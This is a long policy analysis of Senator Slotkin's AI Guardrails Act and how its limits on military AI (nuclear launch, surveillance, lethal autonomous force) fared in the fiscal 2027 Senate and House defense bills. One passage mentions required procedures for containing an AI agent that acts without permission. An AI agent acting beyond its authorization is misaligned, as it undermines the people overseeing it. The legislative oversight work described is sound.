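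Rounds said that "you just have to try to keep up as best you can," but he did not say that there should be no limits. His point about speed is a stronger objection to a statute than to a directive, since Hegseth can revise a directive in weeks. It applies much less to the nuclear ban than to technical definitions. His point about adversaries applies mostly to autonomous weapons, and Slotkin meant her waiver for such cases. If China fielded drones that were too fast for supervised American weapons to counter, the Secretary could waive the limit, as long as the autonomous replacement made no more errors than people do. If it made more, the bill would require the United States to do without it, even at a military disadvantage.

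Jim Banks of Indiana concentrated on planning. In his March letter about the Pentagon's new steering committee on advanced AI, he asked Hegseth for a briefing within 60 days and suggested that it focus on competition with China. Basumallik and colleagues consider this useful because the committee could easily lose momentum unless members of Congress keep asking about it. The letter concerned how the department prepares for more powerful AI, not whether to prohibit it from using AI in certain ways.

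The Senate committee also added Tom Cotton and Mark Kelly's bill on troops' skills to its draft as a separate section. The section would have the Pentagon assess how using AI affects the "maintenance and retention of essential warfighter skills", according to Liang.

This is only a study, but it bears on whether human oversight works. An intelligence analyst who has only ever approved an AI system's suggested targets also counts as a human making the final decision. But that analyst may not know how to spot an error, such as a school mistaken for a barracks, that someone who has picked targets by hand for years might notice.

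A loss of skills would also weaken the error test in Slotkin's waiver. Suppose operators make mistakes in 3% of engagements today and in 6% after years of relying on AI. A weapon that errs 5% of the time would fail the test now but pass it later without having improved. The assessment that Cotton and Kelly want could show Congress that this was happening, but S. 4113 includes no provision that would.

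Republican leaders were much less willing to legislate on the AI industry. John Barrasso of Wyoming, the second-ranking Senate Republican, said in September that he did not see a solution far enough along to get a vote. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, was working toward a possible markup but was unsure of bipartisan agreement. Thom Tillis of North Carolina rejected Trump's description of the danger as a hoax, but he wanted the industry to design its own rules before Congress wrote some of them into law. Several senators said their party had not discussed AI regulation in depth at its policy lunch that week, according to Roll Call.

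These statements are weak evidence of how the same people would vote on limits for the Pentagon, because a senator can oppose regulating private companies and still want rules for a government department. House Speaker Mike Johnson's argument that companies can police themselves is also hard to reconcile with the administration's treatment of Anthropic, which Hegseth punished for trying to police the use of its own product. Johnson could answer that he was talking about how fast companies develop AI, while Anthropic was telling a customer what to do with it. But if companies may not set limits on military use, any limits have to come from the government.

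Trump wrote in September that his administration already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies. It had been using some of that power. In June he asked companies to submit new models for a voluntary 30-day review, NOTUS reported, and in August officials told the largest developers that the government would check new models for dangers such as helping to make biological weapons. Josh Hawley of Missouri said he was glad the administration was doing informal testing but wanted "a little more process around it" in law. He was speaking of civilian AI, but Slotkin could make the same argument about the Pentagon's assurances.

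### The "illegal orders" video

Slotkin already had a bad relationship with the administration when she introduced the bill. In November 2025, she and five other Democrats with military or intelligence backgrounds released a video telling service members that they could refuse illegal orders. Trump accused them of sedition. The Independent mentioned the video in its report on S. 4113, but it did not quote anyone who cited the video as a reason to oppose the bill, and neither did NOTUS or Responsible Statecraft.

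Kelly's case suggests that the video did not stop Republican senators from working with the people in it. Kelly, a former Navy captain, appeared in it with Slotkin, and Hegseth began proceedings to lower his retirement rank. Cotton still sponsored a bill with Kelly, and the committee's Republican majority accepted much of Kelly's proposal on autonomous weapons. The video's effect on the White House is harder to judge, because the White House had reasons to dislike new limits on the Pentagon whoever proposed them.

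The video and the bill have a practical connection because service members must refuse clearly illegal orders, and S. 4113 would outlaw some orders that may be lawful now. If a commander ordered the analyst to search phone data from the protest today, the analyst would have to weigh constitutional questions that courts have not settled. Under Slotkin's bill, the analyst could ask for the individualized legal basis and, if there was none, cite a statute that forbids the search.

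## How much of the bill entered the House and Senate defense bills?

On 2 June 2026, a week before the Senate Armed Services Committee marked up its defense bill, Senator Slotkin told NOTUS that she expected the AI Guardrails Act to be in the base text. She took this as a sign of bipartisan agreement, because a controversial proposal "wouldn't have made it in there." On 12 June, after the committee had voted, her office listed the act as one of three of her bills that the committee had included.

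According to Liang, who analyzed the text for the Arms Control Association, the AI language largely tracks the bill that Senators Coons and Reed introduced on 8 June, with substantial portions of Senator Kelly's bill added. Liang mentions S. 4113 only in a list of other proposals.

The text mostly supports Liang. The main limits are in section 1647 of the U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), the fiscal 2027 NDAA as the committee reported it on 15 June. Section 1647 covers the same three subjects as S. 4113 but uses little of Slotkin's wording and omits her error-rate test for waivers.

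### What can Slotkin take credit for?

The clearest trace of S. 4113 is in the surveillance clause. The phrase "regardless of the origin of the data used" appears in S. 4113 in March, in the Coons-Reed bill and in section 1647. All three also list monitoring, tracking, profiling and targeting as forbidden activities. The most important phrase in S. 4113, "individualized, articulable legal basis", also appears in the Coons-Reed bill, but the committee dropped it.

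Both accounts could be right. Slotkin made her prediction six days before Coons and Reed introduced their bill. Reed is the committee's senior Democrat, so he would normally negotiate the base text with the Republican chairman, Roger Wicker. The Coons-Reed bill may have been a stand-alone version of language that was already under negotiation and contained some of Slotkin's phrases. This is only an inference from the dates and the shared wording.

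Other members can also claim credit for these provisions. Liang traces the ban on AI deciding a nuclear launch to a 2023 effort by three Democrats (Markey, Lieu and Beyer) and a Colorado Republican, Ken Buck. Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand's office also listed the nuclear ban and the surveillance limit among her wins. These claims do not contradict each other, because several senators can contribute to one section. But Slotkin said she had worked to include "my AI Guardrails Act," which suggests that the committee adopted her bill. It adopted only rules on the same subjects and a few of her words.

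Her office also described the rules as stronger than they are. It said they would give a human "ultimate decision authority" when autonomous weapons fire, but section 1647 requires "ultimate human responsibility". A commander could have that responsibility for 20 drones in a valley without deciding which tanks they attack. The office also said that AI could not be used to spy on the American people, but section 1647 would allow any surveillance that other laws permit.

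Slotkin's office claimed credit for three more AI provisions. One writes the Pentagon's existing policy on autonomous weapons into law, which section 1647 largely does. The other two go beyond S. 4113. One would require the Pentagon to develop a joint doctrine for using AI, much as it did for counterinsurgency during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. The other would require AI suppliers to disclose a list of their systems' components, which section 1652 covers.

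The Senate bill also has a section 1653, titled "Requirements for human oversight of use of force by the Department of Defense". Judging by the title, it could add to the limits on lethal force, so a rule missing from section 1647 may still appear elsewhere in the bill.

Slotkin was largely right that the base text showed bipartisan agreement. Republicans accepted the AI limits even though they were clearly willing to reject her proposals. At the same markup, they defeated on a party-line vote an amendment she supported to keep the military away from polling places, ballots and voting machines. But the version they accepted opens with an instruction to the Pentagon to use more AI, so the agreement did not extend to everything in S. 4113.

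The committee approved the full defense bill by 18 votes to 9. Slotkin voted against it because it cost $1.15 trillion and did not address the war with Iran, but she did not rule out supporting it on the Senate floor.

### The reviews in section 1647

Section 1647 would add section 4577 to Title 10 of the United States Code, the permanent law on the armed forces, so its rules would remain in force after fiscal 2027 unless Congress changed them.

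Much of the new section turns Directive 3000.09 into statute. S. 4113 would do this by requiring weapons to be consistent with the directive as it stood in January 2023. Section 1647 instead sets out its own review process, with one review before prototyping or formal development and another before fielding. In the first, officials would repeat the directive's check on the time and area of an attack. They would also check that the weapon's design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that lawyers have completed a preliminary review. Before fielding, the developers would have to demonstrate the safeguards and have a way to detect changes in the environment or data that could make the weapon fail.

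If Hegseth's rewrite of the directive had removed one of the two rounds, section 1647 would restore it. But like the Coons-Reed bill, it would replace the directive's three decision-makers with one, the under secretary for research and engineering, who would have to consult the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs in both rounds. The Secretary could designate someone else to decide. The under secretary for policy, who can now block a weapon, would have no formal role.

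As in the Coons-Reed bill, approvals would last three years. The department would also have to review weapons it had exempted under earlier rules. But a "substantially similar variant" of an approved weapon would count as approved, and section 1647 does not define the phrase. A manufacturer could argue that a drone with new targeting software is only a variant of the old one. The testing rules would still require the department to check later changes, but the senior officials might not review the drone again until the three-year approval expired.

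The reviews would also cover some AI that S. 4113 does not restrict. Besides lethal autonomous weapons, section 1647 applies to AI used in "lethal targeting engagements" to confirm that a target is legitimate, support a person's decision to attack, find and track the target, or calculate how to strike it. A program that helped an analyst confirm that a building was a barracks would need testing and approval even if a person made the final decision. Such testing might have helped prevent the kind of error behind the school strike in Iran, if it had included out-of-date data.

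It is unclear which targeting tools the rules cover, though. The list of four functions uses "and" instead of "or", so a lawyer could argue that a tool must support all four before the rules apply. A program that only suggests possible targets, before anyone tries to confirm them, might also fall outside the list.

### Kelly's contribution

The phrase "ultimate human responsibility" comes from Kelly's bill. Section 1647 defines it as a commander's or operator's ability to understand the situation in which the weapon is operating, supervise or stop the weapon, and make sure its use is legal.

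Most of the section's design features follow from that idea. Operators should be able to watch the weapon during a mission, intervene or end its use of force, and take manual control if an enemy jams or deceives it. They should also have enough information about its status and reasoning to control it. The department would keep records of the data behind each choice of target, the software's logic and what the operators did. If a strike hit the wrong building, investigators could use these records to find out whether a person or the software had chosen it.

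Kelly's two limiting phrases also remained, so the department must provide these features only as far as practicable, and must provide the means to supervise and stop a weapon only when they suit the weapon's design.

A stricter part of section 1647 requires personnel to "consistently monitor" deployed AI-enabled autonomous weapons and to keep a means of shutting down any that behave in unintended or illegal ways. This requirement contains neither qualifying phrase. If an enemy jammed the radio link to the drones in the valley, it would seem to require them to stop, while the design rule would let the department argue that they were built to work alone. Unless Congress chose between the two rules, the department's lawyers would later have to decide which to follow.

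Section 1647 would also require regular tests of whether operators can still identify targets and judge threats without AI. The tests would help commanders keep their units fighting after an AI system failed and help prevent the skill loss that Cotton and Kelly want the Pentagon to study. Operators could report an unreliable weapon without fear of reprisal.

The director of operational test and evaluation, or a designee, would have to ensure that each system works in realistic conditions against an enemy that adapts. Testers would look for unexpected behavior, check resistance to cyberattack, and confirm that engineers can quickly retrain the software on new data. Weapons that pose a moderate or high risk to people if they fail would have to undergo every test, but testers could skip irrelevant tests for low-risk weapons.

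This is broader than Kelly's original proposal, which would have made the director certify unsupervised weapons, but less formal, because section 1647 does not mention a certificate. It also does not set a passing score. Test plans must be able to establish a weapon's reliability to a "sufficient standard" given the possible consequences of an unintended attack. S. 4113, by contrast, would have compared a weapon that needed a waiver with trained people. In the earlier example, operators make mistakes in 3% of engagements. Under section 1647, officials could still approve a weapon that makes mistakes in 5% if they considered that sufficient.

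The Senate text also includes Kelly's incident database and its coverage of near misses. Analysts would look for patterns in the reports and send the lessons to other units, but the section does not require the department to share the reports with Congress.

Under Kelly's amendment, Hegseth could still rewrite the directive, as long as the new version met the minimum in the statute, and that minimum would allow weapons that choose their own targets. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer therefore overstated the amendment's effect when they wrote that it would effectively override Trump's order to rewrite the directive, by stopping the Pentagon from removing people from the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to attacking it.

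### The three prohibitions

Section 1647 has a ban for each of S. 4113's three subjects. Each ban begins "Except as may be provided in another statute", so a different law could authorize what it forbids.

Section 1647 replaces Slotkin's proposed ban on using AI to carry out a nuclear launch with a ban on using it "for the decision to initiate" one. Software could therefore still carry out a launch that the President had ordered, a gap the Coons-Reed bill also has.

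The word "for" also leaves it somewhat unclear whether AI may give advice. If an AI system ranked the President's options during an attack, a strict reader could say that the department was using it "for" the decision. The drafters more likely meant to stop AI from making the decision itself. Gillibrand's bill would have gone further by keeping AI out of nuclear targeting, but the committee did not include that ban, according to Liang.

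The surveillance clause is much weaker than Slotkin's. It would protect people "reasonably believed to be in the United States", including the foreign student in Ohio, and it mentions collecting and analyzing information as well as tracking people. But it keeps the Coons-Reed exception for activities that follow other laws. Section 1647 would require only that the surveillance be otherwise legal, which the department already has to ensure, whereas S. 4113 would require a legal reason for watching a particular person.

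The department could therefore let the military analyst from the earlier example use AI and purchased phone data to list people near a protest, unless this already violated the Constitution or another law. The clause on the data's origin would not change that. Section 1647 also leaves out Slotkin's rule against using AI solely to monitor activities protected by the First Amendment.

The lethal-force clause is the closest to S. 4113. It would forbid lethal force by an autonomous weapon without "appropriate levels of human judgment", the standard Slotkin took from the directive. The committee left out her words "and supervision", although the duty to monitor deployed weapons partly serves the same purpose.

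The committee's definition of an autonomous weapon matters more than the missing words. Under the directive, a weapon that searches for any tank of a certain model is autonomous, but Section 1647 excludes a weapon whose only autonomous feature is "terminal guidance" (steering in the last part of its flight) toward a "target class" that an operator has designated.

Suppose a crew fires a missile toward a column of vehicles, and in its last seconds the missile selects a tank of the designated model. The missile would probably be an autonomous weapon that needs senior approval under the directive, but it might not be autonomous under section 1647, in which case neither the reviews nor the ban would apply. Drones that search a valley for two hours would probably still count, because they do much more than steer themselves at the end. But section 1647's definition would give manufacturers a reason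 to call as much of a weapon's search as possible "terminal guidance."

This may be a drafting mistake. Elsewhere, section 1647 exempts terminal guidance from the reviews only when a person has individually designated the target and the weapon does not choose among several. That exemption would add little if the definition already excluded weapons that pursue a whole class of targets. S. 4113 avoids the problem by keeping the 2023 directive's rules.

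### The clauses that could undo the limits

Two provisions near the end of section 1647 could do more to weaken it than any wording in the bans.

The first restricts the section to lethal autonomous weapons and AI used in lethal targeting. Other systems "are not subject to the requirements of this section". Software that searches phone records for the names of protesters is neither a weapon nor a targeting tool, so the department could argue that the surveillance ban does not apply to it. On that reading, the ban would cover almost none of the surveillance that Slotkin was trying to stop.

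This reading can reasonably be disputed. A ban on certain uses may not be one of the section's "requirements", and courts try to avoid interpretations that make part of a statute pointless. Section 1647 also orders privacy assessments for AI that uses medical or other protected personal records, which would be an odd rule if the drafters had been thinking only about weapons. But section 1647 does not give people a right to sue over surveillance, so for some time the department's own lawyers would probably decide which reading applies. Congress could remove the doubt by adding a sentence that applies the surveillance ban to every AI system the department uses.

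The nuclear ban is safer. A system that could decide by itself to launch a missile would probably count as a lethal autonomous weapon.

Under the second provision, the section must not be interpreted as preventing the "lawful use" of military capabilities, or the "rapid development and deployment" of military AI in a national security crisis, a conflict or a war. The United States was at war with Iran when the committee approved this text, and "crisis" could describe much of what the Pentagon deals with in peacetime. Reviews and tests take time, so officials in a hurry could skip them on the grounds that they would prevent rapid deployment.

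A provision of this kind normally helps courts interpret unclear language and does not cancel clear duties. The three bans may also be harder to set aside than the reviews, because the provision protects only "lawful" use, and a use that section 1647 forbids would be unlawful unless another statute allowed it. But the department could argue that "lawful" refers only to other laws, which would weaken the bans too.

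Even so, Slotkin's waiver, with its written certification, error test and time limit, is a much more disciplined way to handle emergencies than Section 1647's wartime clause. Section 1647 has no waiver procedure, so officials could rely on the clause without signing anything. The department might not have to tell Congress either. The fiscal 2026 act requires it to report waivers of the directive, but it could say that it had only interpreted the new statute, not waived the directive.

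The last sentence of the wartime provision describes the whole section as temporary until the technology matures enough to need less direct oversight. It sets no end date and doesn't say who decides when the technology has matured. The limits would stay in force until Congress repealed them, but the sentence would help anyone who wanted to read them narrowly.

Wilbanks and Chappell (2026), in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, welcomed Congress's steps toward regulation but warned that important gaps remain in protecting civilians. The wartime clause is an obvious gap, since civilians most need careful testing of weapons during a war.

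### The committee also wants more autonomy

Section 1647 opens with the Coons-Reed policy that the department should "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI as far as practicable, with appropriate human oversight. S. 4113 endorses military AI only in a nonbinding statement.

Other parts of the Senate bill would support that policy with money and organization. According to the Senate Armed Services Committee's summary, the bill authorizes more than $1 billion extra for unmanned systems at sea. Section 917 provides for a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command, which would train forces and develop doctrine for such weapons. Hegseth's planned Autonomous Warfare Command needs this kind of authorization from Congress.

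The committee also wants the department to use AI agents, programs that plan and carry out tasks with little human help, "at scale and speed". Section 1641 would create a shared system for finding and running them. Section 1642 would require binding security standards by 15 December 2027, including limits on what agents may do and procedures for containing one that acts without permission. The department could deploy many agents before then, because the bill does not make it wait for the standards. Section 1647 would require a review of the agents only if they helped with lethal targeting.

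Slotkin's staff had also called for fielding AI quickly and at scale, so this part of the Senate bill is consistent with her aims. But the two texts differ on what happens when speed and review conflict. S. 4113 would require the department to do the reviews unless a senior official took responsibility for an exception, while section 1647 has a clause that officials could use to put speed first during a war.

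### The House version

The House committee had finished before the Senate committee began. It debated its bill, H.R. 8800, for 14 hours, considered about 900 amendments and approved it 44 to 12 shortly before midnight on 4 June, according to the Washington Examiner's *House Armed Services Committee advances $1.15 trillion NDAA after 14-hour debate* (2026). MeriTalk gives the same date and vote, but Liang dates the approval to 5 June.

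The House counterpart to section 1647 started as section 1513 of a subcommittee draft, the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. That section would order the Pentagon to update its policies, including Directive 3000.09, on autonomous weapons and on AI that recommends or influences decisions about using force. According to Liang, the version the full committee approved takes the same approach, but is less detailed than the Senate bill and defers more to the Pentagon.

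Some section numbers changed between the draft and the committee's final version. For example, a quantum computing policy moved from section 231 to section 251 in the U.S. House of Representatives' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The AI policy section may therefore have a different number in later versions.

Section 1513 lists topics that the Secretary's new policies must address, but the Secretary would decide what the policies say on each one. They must cover approval and oversight, ways for operators to intervene, records that make decisions traceable, and testing that matches the risk of the mission. They must also set procedures for fielding weapons quickly after a change in software or data, and safeguards for systems with temporary permission to operate.

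Section 1513 does not ban AI in nuclear launches, limit surveillance or prohibit lethal force without human judgment. Hegseth could write a policy that let one official approve any autonomous weapon and did not require a way to stop it after an enemy jammed its link. He could still argue that he had complied, because the policy addressed approval and intervention. The section's call for "combat-effective" intervention rules would help him defend weak ones. The department would not have to pause any existing program while it worked on the update.

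The subcommittee prepared this text in May, before Trump ordered his own rewrite of the directive in NSPM-11. If Hegseth issued that rewrite on time, in early September, the House provision would make him revisit a policy he had just finished. That could still be useful, because Trump's order gave little detail about what the rewrite should contain, and the House list could reveal topics that the rewrite missed.

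The House text is better than the Senate text on reports to Congress. It would require the department to report on its progress within 180 days of enactment and brief the defense committees within 30 days of finishing the update. The department would then report at least twice a year through 2032 on which systems and uses it had reviewed and whether it had approved, restricted or suspended them. The Senate bill would require a yearly report until January 2037 on the "administration" of section 1647, but it doesn't list what the report must contain.

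Two other House provisions overlap with the Senate's. Section 1501 of the subcommittee draft would create a program to report and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities from development through operation. It would cover AI throughout the department, including failures in ordinary office software that the Senate's repository, which is for weapons and lethal targeting, would probably miss. Section 231 of the committee's final version would set up a pilot program on technology to verify that a human authorized "consequential actions" and identify who did. This could make any rule about human approval easier to enforce, because the technology could also reveal strikes that nobody approved.

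### S. 4113 and the two defense bills side by side

The table compares S. 4113 with section 1647 of the Senate committee's bill and section 1513 of the House subcommittee's draft.

| Subject | S. 4113 | Senate text | House text | What happened to Slotkin's limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear launch | No AI to carry out a launch | No AI for the decision to launch | No rule | Replaced in the Senate, absent in the House |
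| Surveillance | Needs an individualized legal basis | Allowed if other law permits it | No rule | Weakened in the Senate, absent in the House |
| Protected speech and other rights | No AI used solely to monitor them | No separate rule | No rule | Absent from both |
| Lethal force | Appropriate human judgment and supervision | Appropriate human judgment | Secretary writes the policy | Kept in the Senate without "supervision", absent in the House |
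| Weapon reviews | 2023 directive is the minimum | Two reviews, one official decides | Secretary updates the directive | Replaced in both |
| Waivers | Secretary certifies need and error rate, for up to a year | No waiver, but a wartime clause | Secretary sets rules for temporary use | Absent from both |
| Reporting | Notice within five days of a waiver | Yearly report until 2037 | Reports twice a year through 2032 | Replaced in both |

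The House and Senate defense bills include more of Slotkin's limit on lethal force than of her bill's other provisions, but that limit was already department policy. Neither defense bill includes the rules that would have made the biggest changes, which are the individualized basis for surveillance and the error test for waivers.

Negotiators must first decide whether to write limits into law or leave them to the Secretary. The two texts are compatible because section 1513 requires the updated policies to be consistent with federal law. Congress could pass both, with the Senate's bans and reviews as the minimum and the House's update filling in the details. If negotiators kept only the House text, none of Slotkin's three prohibitions would survive. The Center for American Progress, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, urged Congress to include robust guardrails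 in the final act.

If the Senate reviews stay, negotiators must also decide who conducts them. Keeping one decision-maker would be faster, but restoring the directive's three would make it harder for an official responsible for developing a weapon to approve it alone. Such approval is a particular concern because the under secretary for research and engineering strongly advocates military AI.

The reporting provisions should be easier to combine. Negotiators could require the Senate's report to include the House list of approved, restricted and suspended systems, and use a single incident program for both weapons and other AI. They could also require the department to notify Congress whenever it relied on the wartime clause to skip a review. That would restore part of Slotkin's waiver without her error test, which the Pentagon would probably resist more.

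The surveillance clause needs the most work. Removing the exception for activities that other laws permit would make it a real limit, but could also block lawful intelligence work, such as surveilling a contractor whom a foreign intelligence court had approved as a target. Slotkin's phrase about an individualized legal basis would allow that case and still protect the people near the protest. Negotiators could copy that phrase from S. 4113 or the Coons-Reed bill. They would also have to specify that the ban applies to software that is not part of a weapon.

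## What has happened to the defense bill since June, and what routes remain?

Both Armed Services Committees had approved their defense bills by mid-June. The AI limits in the Senate version then depended on whether Congress could pass a fiscal 2027 NDAA, and by 30 November 2026 it had not. The House had passed its bill by four votes, but Senate Democrats had stopped the Senate from starting debate on the Senate bill.

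### The votes in June and July

On 30 June the House rejected the "rule" for the NDAA by 224 votes to 198, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). A rule is a resolution that sets the terms of debate for a major bill and lists the amendments members may offer. The House votes on it before debating the bill, and the majority party normally supplies the votes to pass it.

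That rule would have allowed 312 amendments. It would also have joined the defense bill to the SAVE America Act, which would impose stricter voter identification requirements nationwide, according to an earlier version of the Congressional Research Service summary. House Republicans passed the voting bill in February, but it stalled in the Senate, where Republican leaders said they did not have the votes. Attaching it to the NDAA would put it before the Senate again as part of a bill that Congress passes every year.

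On 21 July the House passed a second rule by 214 votes to 211. It allowed 320 amendments and kept the voting bill, so it was almost the same as the one the House had rejected three weeks earlier. The voting bill alone therefore doesn't explain why the first rule failed and the second passed.

The House passed the NDAA the next day, 216 to 212, mostly along party lines. Adam Smith of Washington, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, said that by supporting anything on defense, members were "de facto supporting this war with no end in sight" (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). The same committee had approved the bill 44 to 12 in early June, a margin that required many Democratic votes.

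John Thune, the Senate's Republican majority leader, moved on 24 June to bring up the committee's bill. The cloture vote on that motion failed on 14 July, with 50 senators in favor and 46 against; it needed 60 votes to pass. Because the Senate never began debate on the bill, senators could not amend section 1647, which contains the AI limits, on the floor. Thune kept open the option of holding the vote again.

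### Did the AI provisions play any part?

There is no sign that they did. CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections* (2026) and ABC News' *Senate Democrats block $1 trillion defense bill in protest over Iran war* (2026) both attribute the Senate vote to the war. Thune doubted the Democrats' sincerity but also identified the war as their stated reason, calling it their "ostensible excuse" in a floor speech the next day, which his office headlined as a response to "hostage-taking" (Thune (2026), in *Thune on NDAA*).

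The national defense total was a second source of conflict. The Congressional Research Service puts it at $890.6 billion for fiscal 2026 and about $1.14 trillion in each of the new bills, an increase of 28%. The House and Senate committees differed by only about $1.5 billion, so the disagreement was much more between the parties than between the chambers.

The AI limits did not defeat the bill. The best evidence that other subjects mattered more is that Slotkin, Gillibrand and Kelly, the Democrats who wrote the limits, all declined to support the Senate bill in committee even though it included AI limits.

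This could help the limits survive, because leaders can settle their disputes over the war and the budget without reopening the AI text. It also means few members are likely to hold up a final deal without the limits.

### From September to the end of November

In mid-October, analysts were still comparing the House-passed bill with the Senate committee's version (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*), which suggests the full Senate had not passed its own. Committee leaders can negotiate without a Senate-passed bill, as they did for the fiscal 2025 act, using the Senate committee's text. But section 1647 would then enter the talks backed only by the committee's 18-to-9 vote.

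Members of Congress were still fighting over the defense bill's contents in November. On 12 November, Democrats were pressing to remove a measure on developing weapons technology with Israel (Ioanes, 2026, *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill*). Congress returned from Thanksgiving on 30 November with less than three weeks of work scheduled. Its unfinished work included the defense bill, a farm bill, nominations and a deal to avoid a government shutdown after 11 December (Political Wire, 2026, *Congress Strains to Finish Lame-Duck Business*, quoting Politico).

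In early November, just after the election, Todd Harrison of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank, gave the NDAA a roughly 50% chance of passing Congress in 2026, according to Marketplace's *Congress returns to Washington after the "blue wave." What's on the docket?* (2026). That is a very low estimate for a must-pass bill.

The previous year's bill also finished late, but it had a stronger position in the Senate.

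| Step | Fiscal 2026 act | Fiscal 2027 bill |
|---|---|---|
| House passes its version | September 2025 | 22 July 2026, by 216 to 212 |
| Senate passes its version | October 2025, by 77 to 20 | Cloture failed on 14 July 2026, with 50 for and 46 against |
| Leaders release negotiated text | 7 December 2025 | Bill still unfinished on 30 November 2026 |
| Senate passes the final text | 17 December 2025, by 77 to 20 | Bill still unfinished on 30 November 2026 |

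In 2025, a dispute over amendments held up the bill in the Senate for more than a month before senators agreed to debate 17 of them, according to Breaking Defense (2025). The Senate then passed the bill with support from both parties, which allowed formal talks with the House to begin. In 2026, the House acted about two months earlier than it had in 2025, but the bill stalled in the Senate.

The last stage can move quickly. The House Rules Committee took up the final fiscal 2026 text two days after its release (House Rules Committee, *S. 1071*, 2025), and the Senate sent the bill to Trump eight days later (The Washington Times, 2025). At that pace, negotiators in 2026 would need to release a text by about 8 December to finish within the scheduled session. Leaders can extend the session, but only until the Congress ends on 3 January.

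Before the summer votes, Trump said he would sign no other legislation until Congress sent him the SAVE America Act. But a stopgap funding law was in force that fall, which suggests that the threat was not absolute.

A bill normally becomes law if the President neither signs nor vetoes it within ten days, not counting Sundays. But if Congress adjourns before the ten days are up, an unsigned bill dies. Congress cannot override this "pocket veto". To prevent one, Congress would have to send Trump the NDAA by about 22 December and stay in session, at least formally, until the ten days had passed.

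### What did outside groups ask for?

Republican chairmen Roger Wicker in the Senate and Mike Rogers in the House, and the senior Democrats on their committees, Jack Reed and Adam Smith, have the most influence over the negotiated text. On 6 October the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, addressed its requests for the bill to these four (*Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*, 2026). Businesses have an interest in the AI sections because section 1652 of the Senate bill would make AI suppliers disclose their systems' components.

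On 22 October the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, appealed for guardrails that would make the department uphold safety, ethics and its legal obligations while developing military AI. That goes further than Slotkin's nuclear ban, which covers only use. It is closer to the Senate committee's approach, which has officials review weapons before development begins.

The House text would meet this request poorly because it would let Hegseth set the standards. A lobbyist who wanted a dependable limit would have to ask negotiators to keep section 1647 and narrow its wartime clause.

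The AI provisions also had to compete with many other requests. Harrison pointed to rules that would let the Pentagon repair weapons itself instead of depending on the manufacturer. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, reviewed its own ideas for a more cost-effective defense (POGO, 2026). Negotiators have limited time for each section, so AI limits that both sides can easily accept have an advantage over ones that need careful redrafting, such as the surveillance clause.

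### How the midterm elections change control

Democrats won control of the House and Senate in the November elections. Republicans keep their majorities in both chambers until 3 January, through the "lame-duck" session between the election and the new Congress (News From The States, *GOP Congress faces funding deadline, farm bill, lengthy to-do list*, 2026). Wicker and Rogers therefore still control the negotiations on the 2027 bill.

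Democrats will take over the committee chairs in January. If the party promotes its senior members, as it usually does, Reed and Smith will chair the Armed Services committees. A chair directs the writing of the base text, decides which hearings to hold and can lead an investigation. To get an AI limit into the base text, Slotkin would then need the agreement of a chair from her own party instead of Wicker, a Republican. Republicans would have to win over at least one Democrat to remove the limit at markup.

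The election also affects how hard Democrats bargain in December. In *Republicans' final weeks in power may be consumed by fights* (Walker, 2026), Rodell Mollineau, a former aide to the Senate Democratic leader Harry Reid, said that Democrats might postpone some fights until January, when they would have more leverage. Nadeam Elshami, a former chief of staff to Nancy Pelosi, said in the same article that the NDAA and government funding were the two things that had "to get done" before January. Both could be right if Democrats delay Republican priorities but make an exception for the defense bill.

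If Democrats waited and the NDAA lapsed, the AI limits in section 1647 would lapse with it, and the Pentagon would continue under whatever version of Directive 3000.09 Hegseth had chosen. Democrats could write a stricter section in 2027, but they would be giving up one that a Republican-led committee had already accepted.

Dozens of House members and at least 17 senators are leaving Congress, and some may skip votes, though Elshami expected them to return for critical ones. The House passed its bill by only four votes in July, so a few absences could decide a final vote if members again vote along party lines.

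### The negotiated NDAA

This is the only route that could put the Senate's AI limits into law before the Congress ends. S. 4113 had little chance of passing on its own.

Negotiators would first have to resolve the fights that stopped the Senate bill in July. Even if all the July supporters voted to end debate on a final text, leaders would need ten more votes, nearly all from Democrats. Those Democrats could demand limits on the Iran war, a lower total for the bill or the removal of the voting bill before anyone discussed AI.

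In 2026, leaders could drop the SAVE America Act, the voting bill, without a separate vote to remove it by putting the final defense text into a different bill. They moved the text that way for fiscal 2026. The two chambers began with H.R. 3838 and S. 2296, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA* (2026), but leaders put the final text into S. 1071. House Republicans who wanted the voting bill could still refuse to support the result, and leaders would then need Democratic votes in the House too.

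Republicans had also tried to advance their election rules through the budget. On the day they passed the NDAA, they approved a budget blueprint that would fund the Iran war and put parts of Trump's election bill into effect (McDaniel, 2026, *House passes Pentagon funding bill and a blueprint to unlock new dollars*). Such a blueprint is the first step in reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass certain budget measures by a simple majority. By 23 November, Senator Chris Coons thought Congress was "out of time" for reconciliation (Beinart, 2026, *Coons*). If he was right, Republicans would have more reason to keep pressing for the voting rules in the defense bill.

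The AI sections then face a separate obstacle because the House text leaves the rules to Hegseth, which fits Trump's June order to rewrite the directive. Negotiators who wanted to avoid a dispute with the White House could choose that text and still say they had acted on military AI. Reed would have the most obvious reason to resist, because section 1647 draws heavily on the bill he wrote with Coons.

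### A report instead of a limit

Negotiators who cannot agree on a ban often require reports or studies instead. In this bill, they could drop the Senate's three prohibitions and keep the House's twice-yearly reports and Cotton and Kelly's study of troops' skills.

A measure without prohibitions attracts Republicans more easily. In October a bipartisan group of senators proposed a bill that would have the Secretary of Defense create new reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). S. 4113, which contains prohibitions, had no Republican sponsor. But voluntary guidance would not stop a contractor from supplying a system that S. 4113 would forbid, or stop the department from using it.

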